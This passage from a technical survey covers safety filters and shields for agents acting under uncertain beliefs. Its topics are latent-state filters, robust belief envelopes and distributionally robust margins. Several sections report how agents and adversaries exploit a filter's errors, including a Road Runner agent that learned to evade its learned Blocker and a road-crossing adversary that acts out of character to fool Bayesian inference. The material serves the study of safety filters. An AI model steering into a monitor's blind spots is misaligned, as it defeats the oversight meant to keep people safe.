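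*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also optimises against bad cases in the internal state. It reports better safety even when the only uncertainty comes from partial observability and the model's errors.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. For a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

share of steps with a miss ≤ α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

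The two new constants come from the calibration of the maximum radius, and both were 0.25 in the hardware test. With these values, the bound for a run of 100 steps is that at most 62% of the errors exceed the radius, with probability at least 75%. For an endless run, the limit falls only to 45%. A robot can crash the one time an error exceeds the radius, or have many such errors far from danger, so we can infer little about crashes from the bound. The bound also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and they may not, because the filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

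### Dangers that cause no prediction error

The slippery zone caused prediction errors because the internal state included the car's position. A variable that the encoder drops may cause none. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system of two variables. In simplified form:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂, h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

The system is safe while h is at least zero. The encoder keeps only x₁, and the control u is always zero. If both variables start at zero, h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01 instead, it grows exponentially, and h becomes negative after 4.6 units of time. In both cases the internal state is always zero, and the learned dynamics predict it perfectly. No monitor that receives only internal states and actions can tell the two cases apart, even one that uses ensemble disagreement or prediction error.

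This impossibility holds only if the hidden variable leaves no trace in the internal state, grows without limit and keeps reducing safety as it grows. If the hidden variable stays small, a safety margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect D as the largest amount by which a state's true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state when both correspond to the same internal state. If x₂ always stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and the reference has x₂ = 0, then D is 0.1, and the filter has to keep 1 − x₁ at 0.1 or more.

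Errors in the learned dynamics need a margin too. For a barrier function on the internal state that never overstates the safety of the reference states, Mootz and colleagues prove

h ≥ −(Lγ/c + D)

Here γ is the largest error of the learned dynamics, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, and c is the constant in the barrier condition. D is the largest defect over all reachable internal states. The designer has to tighten the barrier by the amount in brackets to keep h from becoming negative. In tests with a cart balancing a pole, the fiber defect showed which encoders this bound was useful for, but the model error didn't. A designer who checks only how well the model predicts could therefore choose an unsafe encoder.

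### How many safe actions does the filter refuse?

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. They group similar internal states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every unsafe action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of the safe ones. For example, if a cell holds 99 safe actions and one unsafe action, the filter must refuse all 100.

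In their test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in a random place. The block appears only in the camera images. The filter brakes the ball whenever it refuses an action. Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of all unsafe actions:

| Source of the internal state | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
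| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The first world model did not represent the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on this model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It still met its 2% target because most unsafe actions involve the walls, but it let through 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, while the filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

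Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut this to about 7%. The other two filters allowed fewer contacts, partly because they stopped the planner in over 60% of runs.

The overlap figures depend on the size of the cells, which are groups of internal states. With twice as many cells, the overlap falls to about 85% for the first model and 37% for the separate encoder, so the measure is better for ranking encoders than for predicting refusals. The filters in the test could also decide differently within a cell, which is why the first model's filter refused 30% of safe actions and not 96%. All the results come from one simulated maze.

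A separate encoder can recover what the world model dropped, but not what the sensors never measured. No encoder for colour images could reveal whether the opaque bottle has rice inside before any spills. The robot needs another sensor, such as the one on its finger, or it has to treat every bottle as full.

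## Can an agent or an opponent exploit errors in the belief?

Engineers usually measure a belief's errors as an average over many situations, but an agent that seeks reward keeps returning to the situations that provide it. If the belief understates the risk in those situations, a small average error gives little assurance that the agent is safe.

### The selection argument

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from the history, so it determines how often each history h occurs. Let p_h be the real risk of the next step after history h. The average real risk per step is then

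Risk(π) = Σ_h Pr_π(h) · p_h

If the belief is the true posterior, the filter keeps p_h at or below its limit d after every history. A policy can make some histories more common, but it can't lead to one where p_h exceeds d, so Risk(π) is at most d for every policy.

If the belief is wrong, the real risk after h is the believed risk plus an error e_h, and the bound becomes

Risk(π) ≤ d + Σ_h Pr_π(h) · e_h

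The errors in the belief may average close to zero under the policy the designer used for testing. Another policy weights them differently, and in the worst case puts all the weight on the largest error.

Suppose a delivery robot can pass through 100 places, the filter computes a risk of 0.5% for each, and the limit is 1%. In 98 places the filter is right. The other two are icy, and the real risk there is 30%. A robot that visits places at random faces an average risk of

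0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.09%

per visit. If the robot's shortest route runs through the two icy places, it faces 30% at each, or 51% over the whole route if the accidents are independent. The robot needs no intent to deceive the filter, and no information about the filter's errors. A reward for arriving early is enough.

Correcting the average doesn't help. If the designer raises the estimate to 1.09% everywhere and the limit to 2%, the filter is calibrated for random visits, meaning that accidents happen as often as estimated. But the shortest route still carries a 30% risk of an accident at each place. Spot checks may not help either, since a designer who inspects 20 places at random has a 64% chance of missing both icy ones.

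If no history is more than r times as common under the new policy as in the tests, the real risk is at most r times the test average. Here r is 50, because the icy places make up 2% of random visits and 100% of visits on the short route. Guaranteeing a real risk of at most 1% would therefore require a test average of at most 0.02%.

The ice was on the shortest route by coincidence, but a search for low-risk options favours errors even without one. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if each estimate Q̂(a) of an action's cost has an error that averages zero, the lowest estimate is still too low on average:

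E[minₐ Q̂(a)] ≤ minₐ Q(a)

For example, if ten routes each have a real risk of 1% and the filter's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the lowest estimate is about 0.54% on average. An agent that picks the route with the lowest estimate therefore picks the one whose risk the filter understates most.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how closely a model must match reality to rule out such mistakes. It calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, the delivery robot's filter prefers the two icy places (1.0% believed risk) to a detour through three ordinary ones (1.5%), but the real risks are 51% and 1.5%. The paper proves that if all policies are available, including those that change over time, such a reversal exists unless the two models rank all policies identically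 or one of them treats all policies as equal. Large sets of policies that stay fixed over time have essentially the same problem.

The theorem covers finite models in which the agent sees the state. It shows that a reversal exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a learner will find it. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which reversals above a chosen size can't occur.

### A filter that infers who is crossing the road

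An opponent can also benefit from errors in the belief. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety filter for a car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. A filter that always guards against both has to leave room for a fast rider even when the person is clearly on foot.

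Their belief-space safety filter avoids this by treating the belief as part of the system's state:

1. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each type from the person's movements.
2. The filter sets aside every type whose probability is below a threshold, such as 20%. It assumes that the person will move only in ways that at least one remaining type could.
3. The filter computes a safety value for the positions and the belief together. This calculation includes how each movement would change the belief, so a type that the filter has set aside can return.
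4. If the proposed action would make the safety value too low, a fallback policy takes over.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the safety value as

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over the car's actions of min over the person's movements of V(x′, b′) }

Here x contains the positions and speeds, b is the belief, and g is negative if the car has hit the person or left the road. The inner minimum covers only the movements that the remaining types allow.

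If the filter computes V exactly and starts where V is at least zero, the car stays safe as long as every movement the person makes is possible for some type that the filter has not set aside at that moment. Hu and colleagues call this condition the inference hypothesis. The probabilities needn't be accurate as long as the hypothesis holds. It resembles the condition for a support-based shield, whose support must always contain the true state. This condition is demanding even when the belief is correct, because a type with a probability just under 20% is the true one almost one time in five.

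Hu and colleagues then trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause collisions. In 1,000 simulated trials, the car stayed safe in 94.3% with the belief-space filter and in 77.7% with a filter that did not use beliefs and guarded against every type. The second filter also ran out of time in about 62% of trials.

The adversary had learned to alternate between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. This kept the belief close to uniform, so the car had to keep guarding against both types. In one trial, the car ended the ambiguity by turning left. To stay on a collision course, the adversary had to move in a direction that a Segway rider couldn't, which revealed that it was a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front of it.

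### An opponent that acts out of character

The 94.3% figure comes from trials in which the simulator enforced the inference hypothesis by changing any adversary movement that the remaining types didn't allow. Hu and colleagues also tested three other opponents. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision or off the road. The middle column is for a policy that also drops unlikely types but doesn't plan for changes in its belief.

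| Opponent | Belief-space filter | Drops types, no planning for belief changes | No beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary held to the inference hypothesis | 5.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| Same adversary, free to break it | 36.4% | 51.3% | 8.1% |
| Adversary that ignores the belief | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Person walking to a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

The belief-space filter failed more than four times as often as the filter without beliefs against the unrestricted adversary. Its 36.4% failure rate may understate the problem, because the adversary had trained under the restriction and was freed from it only for the test.

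For example, suppose the car initially considers a pedestrian and a rider equally likely, and each slow step is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider. After three slow steps, the probability of a rider is 1/9, or 11%, which is below the threshold. A rider who has gone slowly on purpose can now accelerate to 8 metres per second, and the filter has left no room for it. Bayes' rule gave the wrong answer because the model assumes that each type moves in its ordinary way, with some random variation, and doesn't include riders who imitate pedestrians.

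All the filters in the table are neural approximations, which can fail for other reasons, so Hu and colleagues also solved a smaller version of the problem numerically to high accuracy. The results are the clearest evidence that breaking the inference hypothesis itself causes accidents. With a threshold of 20%, the belief-space filter had no failures in 1,000 trials while the person kept to the hypothesis. When the person could also act like types with a probability as low as 5%, it failed in 3.3% of trials. The filter without beliefs never failed in either case, but it took about 6.3 seconds to complete the task, compared with 4.8 for the belief-space filter.

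Hu found a similar pattern in 20,000 runs to certify the filter. Of the 475 runs in which the inference hypothesis failed, 338 (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Difficult starting positions could account for part of this difference, since they may make both inference and driving harder.

The filter can recover from a wrong belief if it has enough time. In one simulated encounter, Hu and colleagues gave the car a 92% prior belief that the person would not cross, with every other destination below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and later turned around abruptly, which violated the inference hypothesis. The belief adjusted quickly enough for the car to avoid a collision, but the car crashed under a policy that had permanently ruled out the unlikely destinations.

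A learned predictor gives an opponent more ways to exploit the belief. In another test, the belief came from Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts traffic. Small deviations from the expected movement could drastically change its predictions within a short time, and the trained adversary used this to steer the predictions while it moved to intercept the car. An opponent who can also choose the sensor errors is even more dangerous.

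### Learners that found a filter's errors

An agent can find errors in its own filter by trial and error. The clearest case is an experiment with the Atari game Road Runner in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked actions that would have led to its death on the first level. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over from the person.

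An agent that dies at the right time in the game repeats part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker, a safety filter, prevented most deaths at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter.

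On average, the agent died 0.002 times per frame with this Blocker and 0.005 times without one. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate to 0.0001. In preliminary runs, the agent had found different weaknesses in an earlier version.

A filter's error can also come from looking too short a distance ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that estimates transition probabilities from the agent's own experience. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other pays better but may lead to an unsafe state. The shield normally requires at least a 95% chance of staying safe for a set number of steps:

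| Shield's lookahead | Average reward | Unsafe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 to 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% |

With the shorter lookahead, the agent took the better-paid road and did exactly as badly as an agent with no shield.

The agent's choices also affect what this shield learns. The shield represents each unknown probability by an interval that narrows with experience, and by default it assumes the worst value in the interval. A well-explored route with a risk between 3% and 5% therefore looks safer than an unexplored one with a risk between 0% and 30%, even if the unexplored route's real risk is 1%. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in an aircraft task. The agent visited profitable states more often, which made them look safer by comparison. It took slightly more risk than an agent whose shield had the true probabilities,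 and so earned slightly more.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the bias from picking the lowest estimate in a common algorithm, SAC-Lag, which raises the penalty on cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds a limit. They compared its estimates during training with the average cost over 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the algorithm severely underestimated the cost and often broke the limit. Their remedy trains several estimators and uses

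average estimate + k · standard deviation of the estimates

With k = 2, this largely removed the underestimation. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that underestimation is still common in this type of method. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) offers another fix, which adds an extra cost in high-cost regions.

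Agents trained with a shield can also become unsafe when they lose it, as in the switch-off tests by Carr and colleagues. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a two-player version of Snake. Those with a shield mostly stopped collecting apples and won by cutting off the other snake. Once the researchers removed the shield, these agents were less safe than an agent trained without one, even if training had penalised every blocked action. If a shield misses a danger, such an agent is unlikely to avoid it by itself.

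None of these experiments isolates the effect for a filter on beliefs. The Blocker judged images, and the agents of Brorholt and colleagues could see the state. A direct test would train the same agent under a correct belief and under a misspecified one. It would then compare the belief's errors along the trained agent's routes with those along random routes. No published experiment seems to have done this. The tests by Hu and colleagues come closest, but there an opponent exploited the belief, not the agent under the filter. (The incentive not to use a sensor is a separate problem, because it arises even when the belief is correct.)

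### Filters that keep learners on familiar ground

A filter can also keep an agent away from situations where its model is wrong. UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. In their block-pulling task, the world model's average error was 43.1 with UNISafe, compared with 59.3 without a filter and 60.2 with a plain latent filter.

The plain filter didn't reduce the error because its fallback policy picks the action with the highest safety value, which favours unfamiliar actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. UNISafe removes much of this bias, but an agent could still drift to places where all the networks in UNISafe's ensemble make the same mistake, as in the slippery zone that Cao and Bansal tested.

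Brorholt and colleagues also found that shields can narrow exploration. In a task where an agent must get past a predator, agents with interval-based shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while an agent without a shield explored more freely and passed close to the predator. When the agent could explore only allowed actions, it eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had led it to an acceptable route. This gives the agent fewer chances to find the shield's errors, but it can also keep it from finding a better route. The standard version therefore takes a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield allows it. Even so, in a task near a gravity well, 4% of runs under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 99.2% for an agent without a shield.

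A filter can stay safe even when the learner has some control over its estimates. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the agent learned how to group sensor readings into estimates of unknown quantities, and the shield used these to shorten the braking distance it required. No shielded agent entered an unsafe state in the experiments. Saunders and colleagues also used a Blocker in the game Pong to keep the paddle from moving too close to the bottom of the screen. It stopped every attempt, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there.

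Selection also exposes errors sooner. The robot on the icy route has its first accident there after an average of 3.3 visits to icy places, while a robot that moves at random has its first accident on the ice after about 167 visits to places of any kind. A filter that learns from accidents will therefore correct the error much sooner if the robot takes the icy route. Smaller errors take longer to correct, since a place with a real risk of 2% produces its first accident only after 50 visits on average. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator or with a cheap robot, but not where a single accident could kill someone.

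## Can a filter guard against a whole set of possible beliefs?

When a sensor's error rates are known only roughly, the filter can compute a belief for every plausible rate and allow an action only if it passes under every one of those beliefs. The filter then works with a belief envelope, a set that contains every belief consistent with the history and a stated range of models.

Suppose the drone's camera in the blocked-passage example has an unknown error rate between 5% and 30%. After one "clear" reading, the believed risk of flying on is 1.6% at the lowest error rate and 11.9% at the highest. A filter with a 5% limit that used an error rate of 10% let the drone through after this reading. A filter that guards against the whole range makes the drone wait for four "clear" readings in a row, which bring the highest risk down to 4.7%. This delays the drone by three time steps but keeps the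 risk within the limit for every error rate in the range.

### Intervals from labelled data

Scarbro and Mangal use this idea to build a shield for agents with learned perception. Their model is an interval POMDP, in which the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly but has only lower and upper bounds on each observation probability.

The bounds come from labelled examples. For each true state, the designer counts how often the perception system reported each observation. The Clopper–Pearson method then turns each count into an interval that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence, however few examples there are. If a camera misreads 10 of 100 images of a blocked passage, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If it misreads none, the interval runs from 0% to 3.6%, so the shield still allows for errors that didn't occur in the examples.

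The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct, so the union bound adds up their error probabilities. One of the test models has 16 states and 16 observations, and so 256 intervals. To be 95% confident in all of them, the designer would need about 99.98% confidence in each, which would make the intervals wider. The experiments mostly used a significance level of 5%. If that is the level for each interval, the union bound gives no guarantee for this model.

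### Updating a set of beliefs

The shield updates its envelope with the same steps as Bayes' rule:

1. **Predict.** For each belief in the set, the transition probabilities give the probability yₛ of each new state s.
2. **Weight.** The shield multiplies yₛ by wₛ, the probability of the actual reading in state s. Any value of wₛ in the interval is allowed. The result is uₛ.
3. **Normalise.** The shield divides each uₛ by the sum of all of them.

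The set of possible beliefs after updates can be hard to describe. Linear programs, which computers solve quickly, need a convex set, one that contains every mixture of its members. If a camera has a fixed but unknown error rate, each possible rate gives one belief, so the possible beliefs form a line. After two updates, the formula can include the square of the unknown rate. With three or more states, the line then generally bends and no longer contains every mixture of its beliefs, so the set is not convex.

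If each state has a separate interval, a convex set of beliefs stays convex after an update. Scarbro and Mangal write that even a single update can destroy convexity, because step 2 multiplies two uncertain numbers and step 3 divides by their total. But with separate intervals, the only condition on uₛ is that it lies between yₛ times the lower bound and yₛ times the upper bound. This condition is linear, and the division turns convex sets into convex sets. Their shield lets the error rates change from step to step within the intervals, so its exact set stays convex. That set is impractical because its number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

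The shield therefore uses a simpler and larger set. For each state, it stores only the lowest and highest probability that any belief in the set assigns to that state. Each bound is the minimum or maximum of a ratio, uₛ divided by the total. The Charnes-Cooper substitution rescales the variables so that the total is constant, which turns the problem into a linear program. With two bounds for each of 16 states, an update requires solving at least 32 linear programs.

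To decide on an action, the shield starts from an ordinary shield for a known state, which lists the allowed actions in each state. Under a belief b, the probability that action a is on the list for the true state is

φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), over all states s in which a is allowed

The belief shield allows action a only if φₐ(b) is at least β for every belief b in the envelope. Since φₐ is linear in b, one more linear program finds the lowest value of φₐ(b) over the envelope.

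Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. The current envelope gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then reports a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if the old one was 0.4 and the reading was as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

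0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

At the other extreme it is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A filter that used the midpoint of each range would compute a probability of 0.727 and allow the action.

### What the shield guarantees

The first theorem is that if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, then, given the history, an allowed action is on the list for the true state with probability at least β. The proof shows by induction that the true posterior stays inside the envelope after every update. The bound holds after every history, so an agent can't get around it by seeking out situations where a single belief would be too optimistic.

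The second theorem covers a run of H steps. Suppose that the system starts in a safe set, and that a listed action keeps it there for another step with probability at least γ. Let λ be the confidence that all the intervals contain the true rates. Then, with probability at least λ over the labelled data,

Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

The proof multiplies the guarantees of the separate steps, which is valid if the history always shows whether the system has already failed. If a failure can go unnoticed, the probabilities may not multiply, as with the two bridges.

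With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 35.8%. To guarantee 95%, the designer would have to set β to about 0.997, and a shield that strict might allow very few actions.

### Tests on four benchmarks

In the taxiing benchmark, an aircraft must stay near the centre line of a runway for 20 steps. It estimates its position from camera images with a neural network, whose error rates come from real taxiing data. In the obstacle benchmark, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells in 25 steps and receives only three different observations. The other two benchmarks are CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and a version of Refuel in which the rover cannot observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

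An agent trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. Scarbro and Mangal kept the sensor's true error rates fixed during each run. They chose these rates from inside the intervals, either at random or by searching for rates that made the shielded agent fail.

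The table compares the guarantee with the share of 200 runs that didn't fail under the harmful error rates. Stuck runs count as not failed.

| β | Taxiing: guaranteed | Taxiing: observed | Obstacle: guaranteed | Obstacle: observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 65.0% | 1.7% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 66.5% | 7.2% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 73.0% | 27.7% | 92% |

The bound is far below the observed safety because it assumes every step carries the largest risk the shield allows. The observed safety is still poor for an aircraft, and many of the runs without a failure were stuck.

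The next table compares five shields under the harmful error rates, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The "sampled beliefs" shield checks a sample of 500 possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all, so it can miss the worst case and has no guarantee.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Envelope | 27.0% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
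| Sampled beliefs | 34.5% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 79.0% |
| Single belief | 37.5% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 56.5% |
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Belief support | 3.5% | 96.5% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield in both benchmarks, although the difference on the obstacle course could be due to chance. It also completed fewer runs. In the taxiing test, 38.5% of its runs ended safely without getting stuck, compared with 48.5% for the single-belief shield. Excluding stuck runs, the two shields failed at almost the same rate, 41% and 44%. Under the harmful error rates, the envelope shield therefore seems to have prevented failures mostly by stopping runs whether or not they would have failed. The envelope shield did better with random error rates, where the same calculation gives 32% and 42%. How bad it is to get stuck depends on the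 system. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake and wait, but a drone in the wind may not be able to.

For the taxiing and obstacle tests, Scarbro and Mangal searched for rates that hurt the envelope shield and then tested the other shields with the same rates, which puts the envelope shield at a disadvantage. These rates may not have been the worst possible. The search used only five runs to evaluate each candidate, and on the obstacle course the single-belief shield failed less often under the chosen rates (12%) than under random ones (16%).

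In the taxiing benchmark, the support-based shield found no safe start and stopped almost every run at the beginning. The camera's readings overlap so much that no set of possible positions guarantees safety. In CartPole, a single reading nearly identifies the state. Every shield the researchers could run there failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck, so an envelope would have added little.

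The envelope required too much computation for CartPole, with 82 states, and for Refuel, with 344. In the taxiing benchmark, a decision took 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 with sampled beliefs and about 0.01 with a single belief. Refuel also had too many possible supports for the support-based shield. The single-belief shield avoided all failures there but got stuck in 84% of runs with random error rates. A shield that used only the current reading, with a low threshold, completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%.

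In a separate taxiing test with simulated images, Scarbro and Mangal added a conformal shield, which checks each action against a set of positions that the current image might show. Under harmful error rates, the shield at its most cautious setting failed in 15.5% of runs and got stuck in 84%, while the envelope failed in 39% and got stuck in 41%. At its least cautious setting, the shield never got stuck but failed in about three quarters of runs. No setting in between worked well, probably because the shield doesn't use earlier readings.

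The envelope is also looser than necessary. On average, the lowest safety probability it gave an action was about 5 percentage points below the lowest found by sampling beliefs with error rates that changed at every step, and about 6 points below when the sampled rates stayed fixed during a run. Sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

### Fixed or changing error rates

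Whether unknown probabilities stay fixed is a central question for robust POMDPs, which use sets of possible models for planning rather than filtering. The planner looks for a policy that does well under the worst model in the set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the probabilities. If a drone drifts because of a dented blade, the probability of drift is unknown but fixed, so nature chooses once. If wind causes the drift, the probability can change, so nature can choose again at every step.

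If the agent can see the state and the designer sets the range of probabilities for each state and action separately, the game has the same value in standard settings whether nature fixes the probabilities once or may choose them again. Bovy and colleagues show that the two values can differ under partial observability. In their example, the best policy earns 66⅔ points against fixed probabilities and 65½ against changing ones. An agent that can't see the state has to rely on its memory of earlier observations, and a nature that may choose again can exploit what has happened so far.

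A filter that guards against changing rates is also safe against fixed ones, but it may be stricter than necessary. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, therefore assume that one of finitely many models is true and stays true. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the worst model for the current policy and improves the policy on that model. In a small example, an agent must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places, and it can sense only whether the obstacle is in its own row. A policy made for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other places. The robust policy has at most a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three. The method can handle more than 100,000 models, but it improves the policy step by step and may miss the best policy.

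Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy can keep a system safe forever with at least a given probability, whatever nature does. If the policy must rule out harm entirely, as a support-based shield does, the question is decidable but can take exponential time. Scarbro and Mangal avoid the undecidable problem by checking one action at a time, but their guarantee therefore weakens with every step.

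### Margins for a whole set of distributions

For continuous states, the counterpart of the envelope shield is a distributionally robust chance constraint. It requires the probability of harm to stay below the limit under every distribution in a chosen set.

Suppose the drone flying toward the wall at 2 metres has a correct mean m and standard deviation s for its position, but the shape of the distribution is unknown. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* proves a general form of the condition, published in 2026, which for the drone becomes

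m ≤ 2 − s · √((1 − d)/d)

At d = 0.1%, the square root is 31.6, while a Gaussian belief requires only 3.09 standard deviations. With s = 10 centimetres, the drone must stay 3.2 metres from the wall instead of 31 centimetres. Under the worst distribution, the drone is 0.03 standard deviations further from the wall than the mean in 99.9% of cases, and 31.6 standard deviations closer in the remaining 0.1%.

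Real position errors rarely look like that, so a designer can reduce the margin by excluding such distributions. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) compares several assumptions for power grids, where the risk is an overloaded line. Applied to the drone, they give these margins in standard deviations:

| What the designer assumes | Limit of 5% | Limit of 0.1% |
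| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom | 1.51 | 5.07 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.11 | 14.9 |
| Only mean and standard deviation | 4.36 | 31.6 |

The assumptions matter much more at the stricter limit, because a mean and a standard deviation say little about very rare errors.

*Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) assumes that the distribution has a single peak at a known place, but doesn't require symmetry. For a limit on errors in both directions, this cuts the margin by a third, from 31.6 to 21.1 at 0.1%. The method also assumes that a distribution with one peak keeps that shape over short time steps, and it returns to the larger margin if that assumption fails. The office robot would need the larger margin because its belief has two peaks. *The Value of Including Unimodality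 Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) describes intermediate conditions, in which a parameter gradually relaxes the single-peak requirement.

All these margins depend on a correct standard deviation. The margin of 31.6 would be enough for Gaussian errors up to about ten times as large as reported. It would not be enough for the laser-scan programs that Rønning and colleagues tested, whose errors were at least 24 times as large as reported. The real risk would then be at least about 9%.

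A designer can also build the set from recorded errors by including every distribution close to theirs. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) and *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) both choose the set's radius from the number of samples so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability, which means the set shrinks as more data are collected.

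Rare events are still a problem, because with a radius of 1 millimetre the worst distribution can move 0.1% of the probability by a metre. To meet a 0.1% limit, the drone must therefore stay far enough from the wall that the nearest 0.1% of recorded positions are still a metre from it on average. A radius much below 1 millimetre would be hard to justify with 10,000 recorded errors if their standard deviation is 10 centimetres. A version of the distance that averages squared movements is less strict, since the same radius lets 0.1% of the probability move only 3.2 centimetres, but it needs a larger radius.

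Recent work has mostly made such constraints easier to compute. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) replaces the probability of harm with the average over the worst outcomes, which turns the constraint into linear inequalities. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) adapts the margin during operation and measures distance mainly in the directions where a disturbance could violate a constraint. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows for errors in the mean and covariance and computes the margins before operation. Its set includes every distribution with the assumed mean and covariance, so at a 0.1% limit its margin must be at least 31.6 standard deviations.

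### What still has to be true

A filter's guarantee over a set of possible beliefs holds only if the set contains the true one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, when models are learned from data, a robust policy achieves its guaranteed result at least as often as the set of models contains the true model.

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. On a wet runway, the aircraft may turn less sharply than the model predicts. The true posterior can then leave the envelope even if every camera interval is correct, and the list of safe actions may also be wrong.

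The camera's error rates must also stay inside the intervals after deployment. Suppose the designer labels 10,000 clear-weather images and the camera misreads 10% of them, which gives an interval from 9.4% to 10.6%. If the error rate in fog is 30%, it falls outside that interval, and labeling more clear-weather images would only make the interval narrower.

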